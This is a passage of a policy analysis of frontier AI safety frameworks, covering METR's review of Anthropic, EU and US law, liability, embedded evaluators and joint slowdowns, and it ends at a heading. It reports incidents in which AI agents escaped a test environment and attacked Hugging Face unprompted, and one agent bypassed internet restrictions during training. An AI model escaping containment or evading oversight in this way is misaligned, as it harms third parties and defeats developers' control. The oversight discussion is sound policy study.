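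METR's main evidence was a combined score on many benchmarks. The Indian Express reports that this score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered more than the benchmarks and put the overall speed-up at a factor of two, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Rodriguez adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

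Whether this crosses the threshold depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it "determines" that progress has doubled. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 neither proves nor rules out a doubling, so a company could reasonably decline to make that determination. But in May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the danger. Under that rule, METR's figures would have been more than enough to meet the threshold.

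The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold compares current progress with progress made without significant help from AI. METR's figure of 1.9 compares it with progress before October 2025, when Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude to write code. If that help had made the earlier progress 10% faster, current progress would be about 2.1 times as fast as without AI (1.9 × 1.1), which is above the threshold.

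Other measures conflict. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2, one of the internal models in the August report, was only about a month's normal progress ahead of Mythos 5 on the combined benchmark score. But on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, a large jump from Mythos 5's 50.3%. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had criticized Anthropic in May for relying on this kind of evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it wouldn't mean that progress was 12 times as fast, because experiments still need time and computing power.

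METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the review, concluding after reading the policy and her colleagues' findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's own figures had been moving in the same direction. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. Both estimates are lower than METR's, though not by a wide margin, and Anthropic published them before METR's findings came out.

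Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

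His argument is reasonable, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes outside reviews will replace trust in developers. Developers have the strongest reason to hide the evidence that would best show whether a model has crossed this threshold. METR's review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models.

Anthropic's conduct fits better with a company that is fairly open about its evidence and somewhat generous to itself in interpreting it than with one trying to understate its risk. A developer trying to understate its risk might well set a threshold that needs a positive finding and leave the strongest evidence out of its public report, as Anthropic did, but it would be unlikely to invite a critic in for 11 weeks when its policy didn't require a review. One company and a handful of reviews are limited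 evidence even for this conclusion.

### Grades for the frameworks

Several organisations grade developers' safety frameworks, which is easier than checking a developer's judgement because the frameworks are public. The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

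The study also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve companies on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy one another or borrow from older industries. Yet seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. Analysing and evaluating risks matters most for judgements of marginal risk, and it has the lowest ceiling. Even a company that copied everyone's best ideas would score only 39% there, so a lack of will isn't the only problem. According to the study, measuring risk relative to competitors,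 as several companies do, could also lead them all to weaken their standards together.

These scores reflect what companies have written down, not how well they follow it, and they involve some subjective judgement. A developer with a vague framework might assess its models more carefully than one with a precise framework. Earlier grades were similar. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Anthropic had the highest marks from both SaferAI (35 out of 100) and the Future of Life Institute (C+). A year later the institute was still criticising weak enforcement.

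Grades also go out of date when a company rewrites its policy. Under SaferAI's method, companies should commit to pausing when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, which had the highest score, dropped its general commitment to pause about two months after the study appeared.

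## What European and American law allows

European law sets its own standard by requiring that the risk from a model be acceptable, while California and New York mainly require a developer to follow the framework it has published. Whether a developer can legally use an exception clause therefore depends largely on which law applies.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
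| Start | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Who enforces it | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state's Attorney General | The state's Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
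| Largest fine | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### The European rule on going ahead

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and its safety chapter is meant for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

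Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, Larkspur may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. This is a pause commitment, and it has no exception for cases where a competitor is careless.

Larkspur still decides what level of risk is acceptable. It defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and explains why they keep the risk acceptable. But it has to leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

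The margin matters when the evidence supports several estimates. In the earlier example, Larkspur's limit was a yearly risk of 1%, and it reported 0.9% although another team might have reported 3%. An estimate of 0.9% would be too high if Larkspur had to stay at half its limit, but would just pass with a margin of a tenth. Few other rules address a developer's choice of a convenient estimate among defensible ones. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so Larkspur also has a good deal of freedom in choosing the margin.

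### Why the position on safety safeguards is unclear

Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether the Code lets a developer cite a competitor's model to justify weaker safety measures, such as filters against misuse. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code, so they are unlikely to have missed an obvious answer.

Much depends on what it means for a risk to stem from a model. Suppose Marlow's model already helps novices make a biological weapon, and Larkspur 3 would help them equally well. The risk stemming from Larkspur 3 could be all the harm people might do with it, or only the harm they couldn't have done with Marlow's model.

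Parts of the Code could support the second reading. It describes biological risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, and Larkspur could argue that Marlow has already lowered them. The Code also suggests that developers study the capabilities of other models on the market, and they must consider the information they gather when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It doesn't specify whether a dangerous rival model should make them more or less cautious. The AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

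The first reading still seems better. The drafters wrote an explicit exception for security, so they presumably would have written one for safety if they had wanted it. They also asked signatories to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But this omission is not conclusive, and the Commission doesn't seem to have settled the question. The answer matters especially to Google DeepMind, whose framework lets it consider similar public models with few safeguards when it decides whether to accept a risk.

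A developer that relied on the second reading would at least have to tell the AI Office in a report before release. The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If Larkspur relied on Marlow's weak filters, it would have to list the possibility that Marlow improves them.

### The exception for security

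The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is narrower than the companies' own clauses. Larkspur could not claim it by pointing to a closed model with poor security, or to an open-weight model that is only as capable as its own.

Without the exemption, Larkspur's security has to protect against insiders and against a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. A signatory can't go below this level just because its competitors have, which limits Google DeepMind's provision for accepting security that matches other developers'.

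The exemption makes sense for theft, since thieves have little reason to steal a model worse than one they can download. But it removes the whole security commitment, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) meant to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. Quill's decision to publish its weights doesn't stop Larkspur's model from escaping. Measure 4.2 would still require Larkspur to keep the risk of losing control acceptable, so the gap may matter less in practice.

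### Comparison with a safe model

The Code explicitly allows another comparison, which works almost in the opposite way to an escape clause. Larkspur has lighter duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that is itself acceptably safe. For example, it can skip outside evaluation and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment. Larkspur must also know the model in detail. The Code assumes that it does for its own models and for any model whose parameters and other relevant information it can examine, so Marlow's closed model would rarely qualify. No model would qualify if Larkspur had reason to think it dangerous.

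Larkspur then has to show that its new model creates no materially different danger, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. It may disregard minor increases in capability if they don't materially increase the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, Larkspur has six months to find another or take on the duties it skipped.

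Small increases could still build up. Suppose each of ten models is 2% more dangerous than the last, and each goes through the full assessment and becomes the reference for the next. The tenth is about 22% more dangerous than the original, although no single increase looked material. The Code doesn't require Larkspur to keep comparing its models with the original, but the AI Office would receive a justification for every comparison, so it could notice the pattern.

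### Who checks in Europe

A new model that doesn't qualify for this treatment must be evaluated by qualified outsiders who don't depend financially on the developer. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that searched early, for instance through a public call, and still couldn't appoint any outsiders can go ahead without them, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

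Outside evaluators test the model but don't decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can examine that decision, and it receives the developer's report with only the redactions that national security laws require. This would avoid part of the problem METR had with Anthropic, whose redactions left the public unable to check the most informative evidence. But a developer has to submit the report only when it puts a model on the market. A model that speeds up research inside the company could go unreported for months, although Measure 4.2 covers its development and use.

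Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models or supply incorrect or misleading information. If Larkspur's yearly turnover is 1,000 in the units of the earlier example, the largest fine is 30. Larkspur gains 100 by releasing early, so it would still gain overall even if it were certain to be caught. The Commission's power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal is probably a stronger deterrent, because it can take away the gain.

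### Laws that enforce a developer's own framework

California's SB 53 requires a framework that covers catastrophic risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. According to Fortune (2026), the law applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

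SB 53 does restrict one comparison, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). Larkspur can therefore cite a textbook, but not Marlow's chatbot, to show that information is already available, which is close to using a baseline without AI.

But the definition only determines which risks the framework must address. Larkspur still chooses the thresholds, the safeguards and the conditions for setting them aside. If its framework lets it lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, it can do so and still comply with a law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

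The law can still make a detailed escape clause more effective. Suppose Larkspur has copied OpenAI's clause and weakens its filters because of a rumour about Marlow, without rigorously confirming anything or announcing the change. It has then broken its framework and therefore SB 53, whereas before that law it would mainly have risked embarrassment.

A company that wants to avoid being found in violation of its own framework has a reason to word it vaguely. If Larkspur promises to stop 95% of attackers and stops 90%, it has broken its promise, but the state would have great difficulty proving a violation if Larkspur had promised only "appropriate" filters. Larkspur can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. European law is stricter because a signatory's revised framework still has to satisfy Measure 4.2.

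SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption wouldn't protect the manager in the earlier example who changes 3% to 0.9%, but it probably would protect a team that sincerely rejects the higher estimate, so the rule deters lying much better than it deters motivated reasoning.

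California's Attorney General has to find violations, and he told Reuters that he was building a programme to do this (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The largest fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

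New York's RAISE Act has much the same limits. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have controlled that standard, and a court might have had to decide whether a competitor's conduct made a risk reasonable. The final act follows California's approach instead.

### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

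Anthropic separates its legal duties from its voluntary commitments. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. It described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy, which could go further than the law or differ from it.

Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model while it has a significant lead is part of its voluntary policy. California could enforce the promise directly only if Anthropic's compliance framework also contained it. The state could still act if Anthropic had made misleading statements about the risk or its plans.

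There is a reasonable case for keeping the two documents separate. A company that can be fined for every missed promise will promise less, and lawyers might remove Anthropic's ambitious safety goals. But readers may assume that the better-known document is legally enforceable. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework could create a similar division.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about how to interpret a developer's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

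The Midas Project argued that the model's High rating for cyberattacks also required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI didn't seem to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had found no such autonomy in its tests, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

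OpenAI also admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for working autonomously.

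OpenAI handled the two uncertainties differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for cyberattacks, but applied that level as a precaution. According to Nolan, it also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but there it relied on indirect tests and concluded that the extra safeguards weren't necessary. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have had to apply those safeguards. This doesn't show bad faith, since the indirect tests may have been good.

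The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling or fine seems to have followed. If the state had taken the case to court, it would have had to prove that OpenAI's reading of its own rule was wrong. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called a possible violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a developer choose and change its own plan, and requires only that it follow the plan and be honest about it.

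### General laws against unfair business and public nuisance

California's largest case against OpenAI so far uses laws older than SB 53. The state sued the company on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

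California's complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped the test environment. No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This objection resembles the argument behind exception clauses, but a company can create a public nuisance even if its competitors do the same.

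California wants OpenAI to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total depends on how the court counts violations, and it would take 400 to reach $1 million. The state has also asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. These remedies could matter more than the penalties, and they don't depend on what OpenAI wrote in its framework.

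### Liability when several developers contribute

People harmed by an AI model can also sue for damages. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which seems to favour a developer with careless competitors.

The usual but-for test of causation fails in the asbestos example that Williams and colleagues use. Five mines exposed a worker to asbestos, and the worker would still have fallen ill if any one of them had not. A court that applied the test to each mine owner separately would therefore hold none of them liable.

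American courts have ways to avoid this result. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law that doesn't bind courts, says that when each of several acts would have been enough to cause a harm, each counts as a cause. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court let victims prove causation by showing that a company's product was a substantial factor in their risk of cancer. If an attacker used models from Larkspur, Marlow and Quill, and any two would have been enough for the attack, a court could apply similar reasoning and hold all three developers liable.

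Escape clauses usually concern a slightly different situation, in which the attacker uses only Larkspur 3 but could have used Marlow's model instead. Marlow's model then contributed nothing to the harm, and courts generally look at what actually happened. Someone who shoots a man isn't excused because another person had already given the victim a slow poison. Larkspur's better argument is that stronger filters would only have sent the attacker to Marlow. It's harder to predict how a court would treat that argument, because Larkspur is accused of failing to take a precaution.

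Sometimes nobody will know which model the attacker used. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't prove which of them had hit him. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. Larkspur and Marlow could face the same burden if both had been careless and the attacker's records were gone.

Larkspur might also argue that it wasn't careless, since its safeguards were as good as everyone else's. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof of it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a tugboat company lost barges in a storm that its crews might have avoided with working radios. Most tugboat companies didn't supply radios either, but the court still held the company liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

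A victim would still have to prove that Larkspur was careless and that its model helped cause the harm, and Larkspur could argue that the attacker's crime was to blame. Damages also come only after the harm and, like fines, can't take more from a company than it is worth.

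## Outside evaluators and joint slowdowns in 2026

An escape clause lets a developer judge its own case, and its competitors give it a reason to go ahead. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan that would address both problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

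He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face together without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

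Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse by customers but do little about the danger Amodei put first, which comes from models that companies use internally to build better ones.

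### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic announced its first arrangements on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
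| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms at Anthropic and adds that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for competitors could leak the architecture, though it generally tries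 to share details when a question really requires them.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's other partnerships are less clearly independent. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it has an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy when they are partners in a project of that size.

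OpenAI's terms are weaker. It can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks or to protect intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but much of the article relies on the published terms. Transluce, another of the four, can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

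In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. He also describes an unusual interview rule: Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

This rule limits how evaluators can use what employees tell them. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that Larkspur's team first estimated a risk of 3% and then published 0.9%. The evaluator would need to find the old estimate in a document before publishing it. If Larkspur chooses who gives interviews, the conversation may never happen. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR's team as they would to a colleague, which makes it more likely that METR would learn of a change like this.

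Access also helps only if evaluators have time to use it, so a team that stays for months should do better than one that stays for days. Three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

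METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled came from a separate project that began before the pledge, according to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat. The finding therefore doesn't show how the new publication terms work.

None of these arrangements seems to let an evaluator stop a training run or a release. They also don't solve the problem of comparing competitors' safeguards. METR will work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle learn whose safeguards are stronger. But Anthropic keeps the embedded team's work from METR's other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects. A team under that restriction couldn't tell Larkspur whether Marlow's safeguards are weaker.

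### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when companies lose that choice. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported bad results risked losing the client.

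The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid the assigned auditors more if their readings were accurate.

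Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

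A public body could copy much of this for AI. It could pay evaluators from a common fund that developers contribute to, and assign them to companies at random. Another team could repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model. Random assignment would prevent a developer from dropping an evaluator that had criticised it. It would work less well with a handful of qualified organisations than with a large pool of auditors, because the same evaluators would keep meeting the same companies.

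The repeat measurements used in the Gujarat reforms are harder to copy for catastrophic risk. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, which they can compare with a legal limit, but a second estimate of a catastrophic risk often can't prove the first one false. An independent evaluator would at least have no financial reason to prefer a low figure. The reforms are therefore more promising for checking test results and whether safeguards work than for judging whether marginal risk is "small".

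Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish polluters. That threat probably helps explain why the plants cleaned up. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem can publish a report, but the developer decides what to do about it.

### Three pauses that did not wait for competitors

The attack on Hugging Face triggered OpenAI's first pause. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and work on Astra, and slowed its broader development. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks for models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

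In September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, but not for less capable ones. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

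Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time.

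None of these pauses depended on what a competitor did, so they show that a leading developer can slow down alone for a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence that it could pause for the year or more that the hardest safeguards might require. If Larkspur is three months ahead of Marlow, a six-week delay would use up half its lead, while a one-year delay would leave it nine months behind.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since another escaped agent could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. Its pauses show that a developer will stop when it has visibly lost control of its own models. A pause commitment is supposed to take effect earlier, after a test shows that a model is dangerous but before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is closer to that case.

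It is also the hardest to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, yet it kept releasing products on time, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

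The same post weakens the argument that investors rewarded the delay. Anthropic joined a group of major share indexes on the day of the announcement, so funds that track them had to buy its shares regardless of the delay. Those purchases may account for some of that day's 15.9% rise.

### "I stop if you stop"

A longer pause probably requires competitors to stop too. In a reciprocal commitment, a developer promises to stop if its competitor also stops and a third party confirms it. With an escape clause, the developer promises to stop unless its competitor continues. The two promises would lead to the same result if developers could observe each other perfectly and always judged honestly. The results can differ when a developer is uncertain what its competitor is doing and gains from assuming that the competitor is continuing.

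The table below gives made-up monthly payoffs, with Larkspur's first. They include profits and each company's own share of the danger.

| | Marlow stops | Marlow continues |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur stops | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Larkspur continues | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

Without an agreement, the two companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing whether or not the other stops. By continuing, Larkspur gets 10 instead of 8 if Marlow stops, and 4 instead of 0 if Marlow continues. Both therefore continue and get 4 each, although each would get 8 if both stopped.

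If both have stopped but each has an escape clause, Larkspur can raise its payoff from 8 to 10 by deciding for itself that Marlow has secretly started again. A rumour may be enough to persuade people who would like to believe it. Under a reciprocal commitment, Larkspur has to keep its promise until the third party confirms that Marlow has broken its own.

A reciprocal commitment also gives Marlow a reason to stop. If Marlow knows that stopping will make Larkspur stop, its choice is between 8 and 4. Anthropic's 2024 footnote gave competitors no such incentive, because the company didn't have to restore its safeguards if a careless competitor improved.

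The drawback is that nobody has to stop until everyone whose agreement is needed has agreed. An earlier Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches described it as one "that never has to be kept". Anthropic's current promise to match its competitors' safety measures has a similar weakness, because one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

A developer could overcome this by going first for a short time. Suppose Larkspur stops for a month and announces that it will continue for another eleven if Marlow joins. Larkspur gets 0 instead of 4 in the first month, a loss of 4. If Marlow joins, Larkspur then gains 4 a month for eleven months, or 44. The offer is worth making if the chance of Marlow joining is above 4/44, or about 9%. The payoffs are invented, but they show that a short pause can be a sensible opening offer even for a company that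 couldn't sustain a long one alone. Anthropic didn't present its delay as an offer of this kind, and its reasons for extending the delay concern its own safety work.

### Verification and the developers outside the agreement

Suppose Larkspur and Marlow agree to stop for a year, and Marlow secretly continues. Marlow gets 10 a month until the evaluator discovers this, and 4 a month afterwards because Larkspur starts again too. Keeping the agreement would bring Marlow 96 over the year. Cheating brings 54 if the evaluator notices after one month, and more than 96 only if Marlow hides it for more than eight months.

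An embedded evaluator should be able to detect a large training run much sooner than that, because such a run occupies many computers for weeks. The evaluator could also report a yes or no without revealing trade secrets, so the information barrier around METR's team would be less of an obstacle here than in a comparison of safeguards. But developers can also improve the next model through many small experiments. An agreement that permits safety research but forbids work on capabilities would be harder to check, since the same experiment can serve both. An agreement would be easier to enforce if it limited something evaluators can count, such as computing power.

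If Quill refuses to take part and is six months behind, Larkspur and Marlow can stop for up to six months before it catches up, or less if it steals a model or learns from what they publish. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which suggests a similar limit for an agreement among American developers. The limit would be shorter if an American company only a few months behind refused to join. The agreement is still useful in the meantime, because each uncontrollable model that the others don't build is one less source of danger.

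Government support for a wider agreement looks weak. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The American and Chinese governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other developers will struggle to catch them. If so, an agreement between just these two would accomplish a lot.

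### Why antitrust law favours acting alone

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to agree on a joint slowdown, the agreement might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, much like steelmakers agreeing to produce less steel.

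Some agreements, such as price fixing and those whose only purpose is to limit output, are illegal "per se", so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. Even under this rule, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

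Larkspur and Marlow would therefore face much less antitrust risk if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own schedule than if they promised each other to slow down. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, though Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and suggested that the government mediate or waive the rules.

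Antitrust law makes reciprocal commitments harder to adopt than commitments with escape clauses, even though reciprocal commitments are better. A company can publish an escape clause without its competitors' agreement, while a reciprocal commitment comes much closer to the kind of agreement the Sherman Act covers. Embedded evaluators and pauses by a single company avoid most of this difficulty. A law requiring every developer to slow down would too, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

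### The White House accord

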